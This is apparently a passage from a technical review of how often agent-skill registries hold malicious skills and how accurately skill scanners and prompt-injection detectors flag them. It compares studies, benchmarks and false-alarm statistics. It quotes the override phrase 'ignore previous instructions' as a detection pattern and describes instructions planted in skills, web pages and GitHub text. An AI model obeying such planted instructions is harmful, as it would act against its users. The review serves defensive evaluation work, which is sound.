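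Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) give the most recent count in *Beyond Maliciousness*. Between 28 July and 25 August 2026, they scanned 6,309 listings from skillsmp.com and ClawHub. A language model read every file, an agent ran nearly every skill in a sandbox, and in most cases a second model assessed the record of the run. They report 206 malicious listings (3.3%) and 132 suspicious ones (2.1%).

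That malicious share is about twenty times Liu and colleagues' figure. Part of the gap comes from different definitions. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat are offensive security tools, which have legitimate uses, and Liu and colleagues counted such tools as benign. A listing counts as "malicious" here if a model's score reached 0.70. Human reviewers had checked only some of the flagged listings, and Pandey and colleagues give no precision for them.

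The estimate also depends on which listings are sampled. The researchers left out the most popular skills and the unused ones, and they warn against reading their results as rates for whole marketplaces. When they expanded their ClawHub sample from 862 to 2,362 listings, the share with any sign of a threat fell from 6.3% to 3.6%.

In Xiong and Zhang's study, two annotators read 180 ClawHub skills without seeing any scanner results and judged whether each raised a definite concern that warranted human review, not whether it was malicious. The skills came from a pool of 276 whose files exactly matched an archived copy. The published error rates imply that about 39% of the pool deserved review. The pool is small and contains only skills that had not changed since March, so 39% may be well off for the registry as a whole, but it is far above every credible estimate for malicious skills. An alert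 with a likelihood ratio of 6 would be right 79% of the time at a base rate of 39%, and 1% of the time at 0.16%.

### When "vulnerable" turns into "malicious"

The most quoted figure is for vulnerable skills, not all of which are malicious. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) classed 26.1% of 31,132 skills as vulnerable. They collected the skills in December 2025 from the same two registries that Liu and colleagues crawled a month later. Their category covers deliberate attacks, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, which they say their method cannot reliably tell apart. A skill can qualify by requesting a software library without specifying an exact version. They put the likely share of vulnerable skills at 23% to 30%, because the language model in their pipeline did not always return the same verdict.

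The earlier study describes a narrower group, 5.2% of skills, as showing high-severity patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent. In the later study, which has the same lead author, the share confirmed as malicious was about one thirtieth as large. Of the January collection, 5.2% would be about 5,100 skills, more than the entire list of candidates.

| Source | Registry and date | What counted | How the researchers confirmed it | Result |
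|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, *Agent Skills in the Wild* | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 | Malice, negligence or a risky pattern | Rules and language models, tested against 200 hand-labelled skills | 8,126 of 31,132 (26.1%) |
| Liu and colleagues, *Do Not Mention This to the User* | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | Deliberate abuse | Sandbox, then two human reviewers | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |
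| Koi | ClawHub, early February 2026 | Malicious skill | Researcher validated each finding | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) |
| Koi | ClawHub, mid-February 2026 | Malicious skill | Not described for the update | 824 of over 10,700 (about 7.7%) |
| Snyk | ClawHub and skills.sh, February 2026 | Malicious payload | Human review of flagged skills | 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) |
| Snyk | ClawHub and skills.sh, February 2026 | Any critical issue | Scanner output | 534 of 3,984 (13.4%) |
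| flyingpenguin | ClawHub, about June 2026 | Undisclosed dangerous action | Auditing tool, partly checked | 9 of 1,500 (0.6%) |
| Xiong and Zhang | ClawHub, June 2026 | Concern that warrants review | Two human annotators | About 39% of a pool of 276 |
| Pandey and colleagues | skillsmp.com and ClawHub, July and August 2026 | Model score above a threshold | Partial human review | 206 of 6,309 (3.3%) |

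People describe these numbers in stronger terms when they repeat them, sometimes on the same page. In the headline of its post, Snyk reports "1467 Malicious Payloads" and prompt injection in 36% of skills. But in the post's table, 1,467 is the number of skills with any security issue, which includes merely fetching web pages, and the prompt-injection detector flagged 2.6% of ClawHub skills.

Holzbauer and colleagues give 46.8% as the share of ClawHub skills that are "malicious" on one page and the share reported as "suspicious" on the next. They then write that other studies found a similar share of malicious skills, citing Snyk's 36.82% and the 26.1% from *Agent Skills in the Wild*. The 0.52% in their abstract is easy to misread as a low estimate for all skills. It is 15 of 2,887 skill-repository pairs, all of which two scanners had already flagged, so it can't be compared with the 0.16%,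 which is a share of all skills.

Xiong and Zhang found that the ClawHub registry's language-model scanner had labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious. Counting both labels as malicious would inflate the scanner's malicious count more than twenty-thousandfold.

Even an accurate count of malicious skills can be useless without its date and the total number of skills at the time. *SkillGate* repeats a report of 1,184 malicious packages in the ClawHavoc campaign, "roughly 20% of listed skills". That implies a registry of about 5,900 skills, which was ClawHub's size only briefly in February. By June, the same 1,184 packages would have been under 2% of listed skills.

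### Measuring the base rate in one's own setting

An operator who wants to know how often alerts will be right needs the base rate, which is the share of malicious skills among those the scanner will check. No published figure is a safe substitute, but the better studies show how to estimate that share.

Before counting malicious skills, an operator has to define "malicious" and decide whether it covers borderline cases, such as an openly labelled password cracker or an honestly described skill that runs an installer from the web. Xiong and Zhang's annotators used a shared codebook under which sensitive capability alone did not justify a flag. An operator interested in both attacks and careless skills should record a separate label for each, because a combined label wouldn't show which one was found.

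Next comes the sample. Simply reading skills at random is slow work when attacks are rare. At a base rate of 0.16%, somebody who reads 300 skills has a 62% chance of finding no malicious ones. It is more efficient to split the registry by scanner result, read all or most of the flagged skills, and draw a random sample from the rest:

```
base rate = (malicious among flagged
             + number unflagged × malicious share of unflagged sample)
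            / all skills
```

Suppose a registry holds 10,000 skills and its scanner flags 500. Reviewers read all 500 and find 20 malicious ones, which gives a base rate of 0.2% if the scanner missed none. To check for missed ones, they also read a sample of 500 of the 9,500 unflagged skills. One malicious skill in that sample would represent about 19 among all the unflagged skills and nearly double the estimate, to 0.39%. If they find none, the upper 95% confidence limit on the malicious share of unflagged skills is 0.6%, or 57 skills, so the base rate is between 0.2% and about 0.8%.

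The flagged skills alone give the scanner's precision, which is 20 in 500, or 4%. The unflagged sample adds an estimate of recall, which here could be anywhere from 26% to 100%. The operator also needs the base rate to predict how a different scanner or threshold would perform on the same registry.

Counts based only on flagged skills can be far too low. In Xiong and Zhang's pool, 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged still deserved review, and they made up about a third of all the review-worthy skills. Pandey and colleagues read every file of 140 randomly chosen skills with benign verdicts and found no missed attack, which puts the upper limit on the share of wrong benign verdicts at about 2.1%. Across all 5,971 benign verdicts, that limit still allows for roughly 125 missed threats, compared with 338 flagged listings.

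To confirm threats by hand, Pandey and colleagues had several people read the skills independently, and a lead reviewer checked every claimed threat against the files. The lead reviewer rejected two plausible claims. In one, a supposed device fingerprint turned out to be a random identifier that the skill generated locally. Two such mistakes in a sample of 140 would have produced an estimate of 1.4%, a large error when attacks are this rare.

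The usual confidence interval formulas assume that skills are independent draws, and campaigns break that assumption. One publisher accounted for 266 of Pandey and colleagues' listings, and they caution that a standard interval would be too narrow. Sampling publishers first and then skills within each publisher helps. Reporting the rate with and without the largest campaign is also useful, because the next month may resemble either. For Koi's audit, those rates are 11.9% and 0.24%.

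Finally, the sample should match the point at which the scanner will run. A registry that screens uploads should sample recent uploads, including those that moderators have since removed. Listed skills will usually look cleaner because some malicious ones have already been removed. *Agent Skills in the Wild* excluded 7,353 skills, 17% of its crawl, because their repositories no longer existed, and suggests that malicious skills were overrepresented among them. Any estimate also needs a date and a plan to repeat it. When Liu and colleagues looked again later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills as in January.

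## Testing a skill scanner and reading published benchmarks

An operator who knows the base rate still needs a scanner's recall and false-positive rate, and will usually take them from someone else's test. Published papers tend to report precision or an F1 score first, and both depend on the mix of malicious and benign skills in the test.

### Converting a test result

To convert a published result, a reader can take recall and the false-positive rate from the paper and apply their likelihood ratio to the registry's own base rate. A paper that gives only its precision P and the make-up of its test set is still usable, because P/(1 − P) is the number of true alerts per false one:

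```
likelihood ratio = P/(1 − P) ÷ (malicious/benign in the test)
                 = (73/33) ÷ (80/60) = 1.66
```

Truong-Le and colleagues reported these counts for Cisco's scanner in its default configuration. They also tested two tools that weren't written for skills: a large set of public YARA rules and Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor, which searches open-source packages for backdoors.

| Scanner | Malicious flagged (of 80) | Benign flagged (of 60) | Likelihood ratio | Precision in the test | Precision at a 0.16% base rate | Precision at 12% |
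|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, default | 73 | 33 | 1.66 | 69% | 0.27% | 18% |
| YARA rules | 73 | 49 | 1.12 | 60% | 0.18% | 13% |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 | 1.15 | 60% | 0.18% | 14% |

Because 57% of the test skills were malicious, a precision of 60% is only slightly better than flagging skills at random. An alert from either of the general-purpose tools therefore gives a reviewer almost no information. Even at the 12% base rate that Koi found on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign, more than four in five of Cisco's alerts would be false.

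F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, also hides the problem. The YARA rules scored 0.72, but a program that flagged every skill would have scored 0.73 on the same test, with perfect recall and 57% precision.

Truong-Le and colleagues properly set their thresholds on a separate development set of 560 skills, choosing six alerts for OSS-Detect-Backdoor, and changed nothing before scoring the 140 test skills. But the development set had the same mix as the test set, four malicious skills for every three benign ones. With that mix, a threshold that flags skills readily does little harm. In a registry with 624 benign skills for every malicious one, its false alarms would far outnumber its correct detections.

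A stricter threshold on the number of alerts would probably not have helped much. On the development set, a randomly chosen malicious skill outranked a randomly chosen benign one 47% of the time for YARA and 49% for OSS-Detect-Backdoor, no better than chance. The figure for Cisco's scanner was 72%. On the test set, though, all three tools gave the most alerts to a benign skill. For Cisco's scanner, that skill had 33 alerts and the malicious skill with the most alerts had 11, so the strictest threshold that flagged anything would have flagged only the benign skill.

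The test also included only 60 benign skills, so the 95% interval for Cisco's false-positive rate runs from about 42% to 67%. Even at the low end, the default setting raises far too many false alarms to be useful for finding malicious skills in a registry. A test this small could not show that a scanner is accurate enough for that job, because a scanner with no false alarms on 60 skills might still have a true false-positive rate of 5%.

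### What a merged benchmark contains

The largest test set comes from *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which merged 13 public collections and removed duplicates, leaving 7,505 malicious skills and 2,235 benign ones. Because 77% of the skills are malicious, precision and F1 overstate a scanner's performance even more than in the smaller test. On a random fifth of the benchmark, flagging every skill gives an F1 of 0.87 for the malicious class.

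Few of the attacks are known to have come from a registry. Of the 8,414 malicious records before deduplication, 413 are labeled in their sources as collected in the wild. Researchers made at least 3,460 by inserting an attack into an existing skill or task, and another 3,944 come from a collection of wild and generated attacks with no labels to separate them. Recall on this benchmark therefore depends heavily on how well a scanner catches attacks that researchers thought of.

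The benign half took more care to assemble. Wang and colleagues rejected about 46,000 of some 48,000 candidates, including skills whose only evidence of being benign was that a scanner had found nothing or a marketplace had not flagged them. Keeping those would have meant grading scanners against the verdicts of other scanners. The filtering left a narrow pool, in which 73% of the benign records come from a single source, SkillTrustBench.

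The benchmark also leaves out skills that are exploitable but not clearly malicious. The source collections contain 1,451 records that describe a vulnerable skill or another exploitable weakness without enough evidence of malice, and the team put these in neither half. A registry scanner will encounter plenty of such skills, and many of them deserve review even though they aren't malicious.

Then there are 34 texts that one collection labels malicious and another labels benign. Wang and colleagues dropped all of them instead of guessing who was right, which removed 34 skills from the malicious half and 3 from the benign half. Three out of 2,238 benign skills looks negligible, but it is 0.13%, nearly as much as the false-positive rate of 0.144% that a scanner with 90% recall can afford at Liu and colleagues' base rate. If one benign label in 700 is wrong, a perfect scanner and one right at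 the limit can get the same score. (The conflicts are not an estimate of the labelling error rate. Only skills that appear in several collections can conflict, and two collections can agree on a wrong label.)

### Skills from unfamiliar sources

Wang and colleagues used the benchmark to train text-based detectors. The best one weights each word and pair of words by how well it separates malicious from benign skills in the training data, then adds up the weights. It isn't a rule-based scanner, since nobody writes the patterns by hand, but it shows how much a test result can depend on where the test skills came from.

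The researchers split the data in three ways. In the random split, they trained on 70% of the skills, validated on 10% and tested on 20%. In the second split, they kept malicious skills with a similar structure together, so that the test set could not contain near copies of training examples. In the source-disjoint split, they tested only on three collections they had not used in training. They scored each split by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for malicious and benign skills.

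The word-based detector scored 0.932 on the random split and 0.916 with similar attacks kept together, so near copies explain little of its success. On the unfamiliar collections, its score fell to 0.665. Recall barely changed, from 96.5% to 95.6%, but the false-positive rate rose from 9.4% to 62.4% because the detector treated the style of unfamiliar benign skills as a sign of malice. The likelihood ratio therefore dropped from about 10 to 1.5.

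Three off-the-shelf scanners took the same source-disjoint test, with settings that the researchers had fixed beforehand:

| Detector | Malicious flagged (of 839) | Benign flagged (of 545) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based, trained | 802 (95.6%) | 340 (62.4%) | 1.5 |
| Cisco, high severity and above | 21 (2.5%) | 6 (1.1%) | 2.3 |
| SkillFortify, medium severity and above | 212 (25.3%) | 272 (49.9%) | 0.5 |
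| SkillSpector, static rules only | 0 (0%) | 3 (0.55%) | 0 |

At a base rate of 0.16%, about 0.4% of Cisco's alerts would be correct. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the scanners because they received only the main instruction text of each skill, not its scripts. The missing scripts may partly explain why recall was only 2.5%, but they probably don't fully explain it, since most of the harmful elements that Liu and colleagues labelled were in SKILL.md.

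The make-up of the three held-out collections is a bigger worry. SkillHarm supplies 728 of the 839 malicious skills and no benign ones. ATR Skill Security supplies 455 of the 545 benign skills and only 21 malicious ones. The remaining 90 of each come from SkillFortify's own benchmark. The table's recall is therefore mostly from SkillHarm and its false-positive rate mostly from ATR, so dividing one by the other mixes two populations. Wang and colleagues say the drop can't be attributed to unfamiliar sources alone.

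They also held out one collection at a time, using the four that had enough malicious and benign skills. This test is more convincing than the random split. The word-based detector's false-positive rates ranged from 50% to 93%, and its likelihood ratios were 0.7, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.0, all far below the 10 from the random split. The surplus of malicious training examples partly explains the high false-positive rates, since balancing the classes lowered the rate on the original three collections from 62.4% to 43.3%. Deleting stock phrases left by attack generators did not change the rate.

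People who write rules by hand can make the same mistake by tuning them on whatever skills are available. The table contains a hint of this, since all 281 false alarms from the three off-the-shelf scanners were on ATR's skills and none were on the 90 generated skills from SkillFortify's benchmark. Including those 90 skills only made every scanner look slightly better.

### Severity settings on 1,500 benign files

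*SkillGate* tests static scanners on a more realistic benign sample of 1,500 skills from public repositories, and on 150 malicious skills that people wrote for the test. It gives results for Cisco's scanner at every severity setting and for ClawVet, a scanner with 54 hand-written patterns. It also tests the 530 patterns that form the first stage of the SkillGate detector, without the language model that normally judges their matches.

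| Scanner and setting | Malicious flagged (of 150) | Benign flagged (of 1,500) | Likelihood ratio | Precision in the test | Precision at a 0.16% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, any finding | 123 | 1,297 | 0.9 | 9% | 0.15% |
| Cisco, low and above | 72 | 280 | 2.6 | 20% | 0.4% |
| Cisco, medium and above | 71 | 261 | 2.7 | 21% | 0.4% |
| Cisco, high and above | 10 | 19 | 5.3 | 34% | 0.8% |
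| Cisco, critical only | 7 | 9 | 7.8 | 44% | 1.2% |
| ClawVet | 134 | 756 | 1.8 | 15% | 0.3% |
| SkillGate's patterns alone | 135 | 406 | 3.3 | 25% | 0.5% |

The five Cisco rows show that choosing a threshold by F1 can lead to the wrong one. Medium has the highest F1, at 0.295. Critical has the lowest, at 0.084, but the best likelihood ratio. F1 combines recall with precision at the test's base rate, and when one skill in eleven is malicious, it makes sense to accept 261 false alarms to catch 71 attacks. At one in 625, medium would produce more than 200 false alarms per attack caught. Critical would produce about 80 but miss 95% of the attacks, so none of the five settings is a good option for an operator looking for malicious skills.

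The likelihood ratio of 7.8 is too imprecise to rely on, because it comes from only seven true alerts and nine false ones. Its approximate 95% interval runs from 3 to 21. Even a ratio of 21 would give a precision of about 3% at the 0.16% base rate.

The researchers chose the ClawVet threshold that worked best on the test files, deliberately giving a competitor an advantage that a scanner in real use doesn't have. ClawVet still flagged half of the benign skills. When a vendor gives its own product the same advantage, the published figure is a best case that the product may never reach again.

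### A balanced test and a registry that disagreed with it

*MalSkills* compares five scanners on 100 malicious and 100 benign skills. The malicious ones come from reported incidents on ClawHub. The researchers recovered 597 samples from the registry's archive, but most were exact copies, leaving only 100 distinct skills. They picked popular ClawHub skills for the benign half.

Two of the scanners depend mainly on fixed rules, and both did worse than chance. Skill-Sec-Scan flagged 40 malicious skills and 50 benign ones, and Nova-Proximity flagged 4 and 25. Caterpillar, which adds a language model, flagged 82 and 40. Cisco's scanner with its language-model review switched on caught 93 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 22 benign ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4. (Nine skills are missing from Cisco's totals, because the researchers counted verdicts such as "suspicious" as neither right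 nor wrong. If all nine were alerts and counted as such, the ratio would be 3.4.)

The fifth was the pipeline that Liu and colleagues used to find their 157 malicious skills. It flagged 9 malicious skills and 10 benign ones. The *MalSkills* team also tried to repeat the original result, but could retrieve only 57 of the 157 skills, and the published pipeline detected just 6 of those. This suggests that a recall figure can become outdated within months. It doesn't undermine the 157 confirmed cases, because the pipeline was built for a survey in which people read its output.

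The paper's detector combines rules with a language model. It caught 92 malicious skills with 5 false alarms. When the researchers used fixed patterns instead of the language model for the final decision, it caught 82 with 49 false alarms, and the likelihood ratio fell from 18 to 1.7. The patterns worked well for finding suspicious operations but poorly for distinguishing innocent ones from malicious ones.

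The conversion gave the wrong result for that detector, one of the few for which it can be checked. The detector raised five false alarms on 100 benign skills in the test, a false-positive rate of 5%. At that rate, a scan of 150,108 registry skills should have produced about 7,500 false alarms and a precision below 5%. It produced 620 alerts, of which reviewers confirmed 400, or 65%. The false-positive rate on the registry was therefore about 0.15%, less than a thirtieth of the rate in the test.

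The gap is too wide to be explained by chance in a sample of 100. One possible reason is that the benign half consisted of popular skills. Most false alarms in the test were on skills that install software, set up scheduled jobs or scrape websites, and popular skills may do more of this than the average registry entry. Bayes' rule gives roughly the right answer when the registry's own false-positive rate is used, so the formula isn't the problem. An unrepresentative benign sample can make a scanner look much worse than it is, or much better, as SkillFortify's did. A figure converted from a published result is therefore a rough forecast that should be checked on a sample from the registry.

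### How many benign skills a test needs

SkillFortify raised no false alarms on 270 generated benign skills, but its author concedes in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* that a sample of real installations "would be the sterner test". The paper also contains a mathematical proof about the scanner's analysis, which readers might take as an explanation for the zero. The author rejects that reading. The proof concerns what the analysis can miss, and an analysis that errs on the side of caution ought, if anything, to raise more false alarms. (One passage in the same paper does claim that the proof guarantees every finding is genuine. The later, more careful passage is the one to believe.)

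Suppose the 270 had been real skills. How much would zero false alarms have proved? If a scanner's true false-positive rate is f, the chance that it passes n independent benign skills without a false alarm is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
f ≈ 3/n        (since ln(1 − f) ≈ −f when f is small)
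```

Statisticians call this the rule of three, which gives an upper limit of 1.1% for 270 skills. The paper's limit of 1.4% is a little higher because it comes from a two-sided interval. Both limits are at least seven times the required 0.144%.

By the rule of three, showing that a scanner's false-alarm rate is below 0.144% requires roughly 2,100 benign skills without a false alarm (3 / 0.00144 = 2,083). The paper's two-sided method would require about 2,660. Of the test sets in this section, only the full benign half of Wang and colleagues' benchmark, with 2,235 skills, is large enough by the rule of three. A clean result on the 1,500 benign files in *SkillGate* would not rule out false-alarm rates of up to 0.2%.

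In practice 2,100 benign skills is a minimum, because a good scanner will often fail a test that allows no false alarms. A scanner with an actual false-positive rate of 0.1%, below the 0.144% limit, would raise at least one false alarm in 2,083 benign skills 88% of the time. To allow one false alarm and still rule out a rate above the limit, testers need about 3,300 benign skills. To allow two, they need about 4,400.

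The formula also assumes that the skills are independent, but skills that one generator produced from a handful of templates are not. A scanner that passes one of them will tend to pass the rest, so the effective sample size of SkillFortify's test may have been well under 270.

A scanner should be tested on many more benign skills than malicious ones, not on equal numbers as is usual. A hundred malicious skills are enough to estimate recall to within about ten percentage points, which is close enough. The false-positive rate has to be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point, which requires labelling far more benign skills.

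### A checklist for a credible test

Hardly any published test of a skill scanner meets all of these conditions. A buyer can still use them as questions for a vendor.

1. The benign skills are ones that people publish and use, and somebody has read them before calling them benign. The sample includes awkward but honest cases, such as skills that pipe an installer into a shell or send their own key to their own service. Truong-Le and colleagues' combined pipeline wrongly flagged a research tool that does both.
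2. Legitimate security tools are in the sample, with their own false-positive rate. Credential managers and penetration-testing skills look more like attacks than almost anything else in a registry, and a test without them will be too kind.
3. Skills that are careless but not malicious form a third group, so that readers can score the scanner against either target.
4. The testers remove duplicates first and then hold out whole collections that the scanner's developers never used. Each held-out collection contains both malicious and benign skills, because otherwise a scanner can score well or badly just by reacting to the style of one source.
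5. The report names the scanner's version, the analysers that were on, the files it could read and the threshold. The testers fix all of these before they open the test set, and choose the threshold for the base rate of the place where the scanner will run.
6. The results include the four raw counts and an interval for each rate. If the claim is a false-positive rate below 0.14%, there are at least 2,100 benign skills behind it.
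7. The report gives recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, or says that the sample is too small to measure it. An average over all thresholds is no substitute. On the random split, the word-based detector ranked a malicious skill above a benign one 98.6% of the time, yet at its actual threshold it flagged 9.4% of benign skills, about 65 times what the registry in the example could tolerate.

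## What prompt-injection detector benchmarks show about false alarms

Benchmarks of whole skills are few and recent. Researchers have done far more testing on detectors that check a single passage of text, such as an email or a chat message, for prompt injections. Several of these tests use harmless text chosen to provoke false alarms.

### How a passage detector is tested

Most passage detectors are small language models tuned as classifiers on labelled attacks and harmless texts. The detector gives each passage a score between 0 and 1, and the operator flags anything above a threshold, often 0.5. Testers either report the error rates at that threshold, or adjust it until the detector flags, say, 1% of harmless passages and report recall at that setting.

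A list of fixed patterns has no such threshold to adjust. Its operator can drop rules or require more matches, but usually can't tune the list to an exact false-positive rate, so a classifier's recall at a 1% false-positive rate is weak evidence of what patterns would catch. The findings about harmless text apply better to pattern lists, because they show which harmless passages resemble attacks and because many classifiers react to single words, much as a crude pattern does.

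### Attack words in harmless sentences

The best-known test of this kind is NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences from Li and Liu's *InjecGuard* (2024). They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, and kept those that ranked much higher among the attacks. The language model GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, leaving 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 sentences with one of these trigger words, 113 with two and 113 with three, and the researchers checked that all were harmless.

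They also measured recall on known attacks and false alarms on ordinary harmless text:

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged (of 339) | Attacks caught | Ordinary harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 336 (99%) | 97% | 73% |
| Deepset | 321 (95%) | 92% | 66% |
| Fmops | 320 (94%) | 94% | 65% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 147 (43%) | 49% | 14% |
| Llama-2-chat | 80 (24%) | 31% | 39% |
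| GPT-4o | 45 (13%) | 79% | 9% |
| InjecGuard | 43 (13%) | 77% | 14% |
| Lakera Guard | 42 (12%) | 53% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 (0.3%) | 28% | 5% |

Li and Liu report the first column as accuracy, so Prompt Guard scores 0.9% and ProtectAI v2 scores 57%, which they call close to random guessing. A detector that never flagged anything would score 100% on NotInject. Llama Guard 3 scores close to that but misses nearly three quarters of the attacks, so a NotInject score means little without the detector's recall.

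ProtectAI v2 flagged the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" because it gave too much weight to the word "ignore". To remove this kind of bias from their own detector, InjecGuard, Li and Liu fed it every entry in its vocabulary one at a time and noted which ones it classified as attacks. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged entries, then retrained the detector with them. Its accuracy on NotInject rose from 64% to 87%, and its recall also rose slightly. Li, Liu and two co-authors later published the work as *PIGuard* (2025), and the detector is now commonly known by that name.

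GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training sentences and the test sentences, apparently from the same prompt, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with its style. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found evidence of this problem in detectors they trained. Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on purpose-written test prompts, but left many on security-related prompts from public collections. One detector with an F1 above 0.98 on its ordinary test flagged about a third of those public prompts. Shire and Kim tried every threshold, and those that kept F1 high all left false-positive rates far above their 10% target. They chose the prompts to be difficult, so the one-third figure does not estimate the false-alarm rate in everyday traffic.

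By 2026, some models raised few false alarms on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports none for its own model, LLaDA-Guard, and false alarm rates that rise with the number of trigger words for several others. Granite flagged 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 12 of the sentences with three. These are general safety models, and having no false alarms on NotInject doesn't show that they can detect prompt injection.

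Harmless text that quotes an attack is even harder for detectors to classify correctly. Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, tested a simple classifier based on short strings of characters. It flagged 11% of harmless texts in the main test but 52% of security documents that discuss or quote attacks. Prompt Guard 2, Meta's newer detector, flagged 21% of the same documents. A skill that teaches an agent to test for prompt injection would contain the same kind of text.

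Lakera (2024), the security company behind Lakera Guard, created the Prompt Injection Test (PINT), a benchmark of 3,007 English inputs. These include attacks, chats, public documents and "hard negatives", which are harmless inputs with words or patterns common in injections. The published scores date from April 2024 to February 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. Lakera Guard scored highest at 98.1%, while ProtectAI v2 scored 91.6% and Prompt Guard 90.4%.

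Those last two detectors flagged 43% and 99% of NotInject. The comparison is rough for Prompt Guard because Lakera scored it only on detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Lakera publishes no separate false-positive rate for the hard negatives, so the overall score could hide a serious problem with them. It keeps the data private so that developers can't train on it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking Lakera's test of its own product. Lakera says the mix of harmless and malicious inputs mirrors what it sees in practice, but doesn't state the proportions.

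### What happens with fixed patterns

Published tests of patterns alone are rarer. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, reports results for the regular expressions in prompt-shield, an open-source detector that he develops, with its other methods switched off:

| Test set | Attacks or harmful requests flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NotInject | none in the set | 3 of 339 (0.9%) |
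| deepset | 1 of 60 (2%) | 0 of 56 |
| AgentDojo | 17 of 35 (49%) | 11 of 97 (11%) |
| AgentHarm | 44 of 176 (25%) | 56 of 176 (32%) |

The patterns did much better on NotInject than most of the classifiers that Li and Liu tested. They match phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so the word "ignore" alone doesn't trigger them. But their recall is poor when attackers use other words. On deepset, a collection with many paraphrased attacks, the patterns caught one in 60.

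The false-positive rate was 35 times as high on AgentHarm as on NotInject. AgentHarm tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, so its harmful requests aren't really prompt injections, and the low recall on them matters little. The false alarms matter more for skills. Munirathinam attributes them to ordinary phrases that pair an action with an administrative object, which are common in requests to agents and presumably in skills too.

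Recall depended heavily on the type of attack. Across three further benchmarks, the patterns caught an average of about 92% of attacks that openly override earlier instructions and 99% of attempts to extract data. They caught only about 37% of attacks in which the planted instruction looks like a normal request.

Corll also tested 75 hand-written patterns and reports 99.2% precision and 14.1% recall. These figures can't both come from the 524-text test set he describes. That set has 248 attacks, so 14.1% recall would mean 35 correct alerts, and a single false alarm would reduce precision to 97.2%. The precision figure seems to be based on a handful of false alarms at most, and attacks were probably common in the test, so it is weak evidence of how the patterns would do in a registry.

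In two large searches of material where attacks are rare, fewer than half of the matches were confirmed as real. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They got 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075, or 43%. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched a month of issues, comments and proposed code changes on GitHub with a similar list of 3,721 phrases. They removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, which left 123 matches. Of these, 7, or 6%, were real.

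Of the 116 false matches on GitHub, 53 were ordinary English such as "return exactly" or "new instructions". Another 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 were tests of software that detects or removes injections. A month of GitHub activity includes millions of items, so the false-positive rate per item must have been tiny, yet 94% of the matches were false.

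The web result looks better partly because of how the researchers counted. The confirmed matches came from only 285 hosts, some of which repeat one sentence across hundreds of pages. The researchers also accepted without further review every match in an HTTP header, a part of a server's response that visitors don't normally see. Without those 5,408 matches, the share confirmed falls to about 30%. A match counted as confirmed if the text gave an instruction to a model, so the total includes site owners telling AI crawlers to leave their content alone.

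A skill registry probably resembles GitHub more than the wider web, because many skills come from GitHub repositories and their authors often write about agents, prompts and instructions.

### Recall when false alarms must be rare

Attacks are rare in real traffic, so *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) set each detector's threshold to fixed low false-positive rates and measured recall, the share of attacks caught, on about 24,000 texts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the original Prompt Guard caught 12.8% of attacks and InjecGuard caught 20.4%. At 0.1%, they caught 9.4% and 6.6%, respectively.

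The largest version of the researchers' own detector, also called PromptShield, did far better. The published rates give these precisions by Bayes' rule:

| False-positive rate | Recall | Precision if 1 passage in 1,000 is an attack | Precision if 1 passage in 100,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.80% | 8.7% | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 65.33% | 40% | 0.65% |

In a million passages with 1,000 attacks, the looser setting gives 948 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, while the stricter setting gives 653 and 999. The stricter setting misses 295 more attacks but raises about 9,000 fewer false alarms. If the million passages contain only ten attacks, even the stricter setting raises about 150 false alarms for each attack it catches.

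At the stricter setting, the likelihood ratio is 653, slightly above the 625 that a scanner needs for 50% precision at the lowest published base rate for skills. But a skill usually contains many passages. If a scanner checks 20 passages per skill and its errors are independent, it will flag about 2% of harmless skills instead of 0.1%. Recall hardly changes for a skill with one malicious passage, so the likelihood ratio per skill falls to about 33 and precision to about 5%.

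These rates are also somewhat optimistic because Jacob and colleagues chose their thresholds using the test data. They say they should have used a separate set.

The most recent comparison suggests that rates like these may not hold elsewhere. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026, not the Liu who co-wrote *InjecGuard*) tested fifteen detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA inserts attacks into emails, tables and code answers. AgentDojo and τ-bench supplied the output of tools in simulated agent tasks, such as bank records and product listings. With false positives held at 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, so its likelihood ratio was about 95 on BIPIA and 2 on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA texts.

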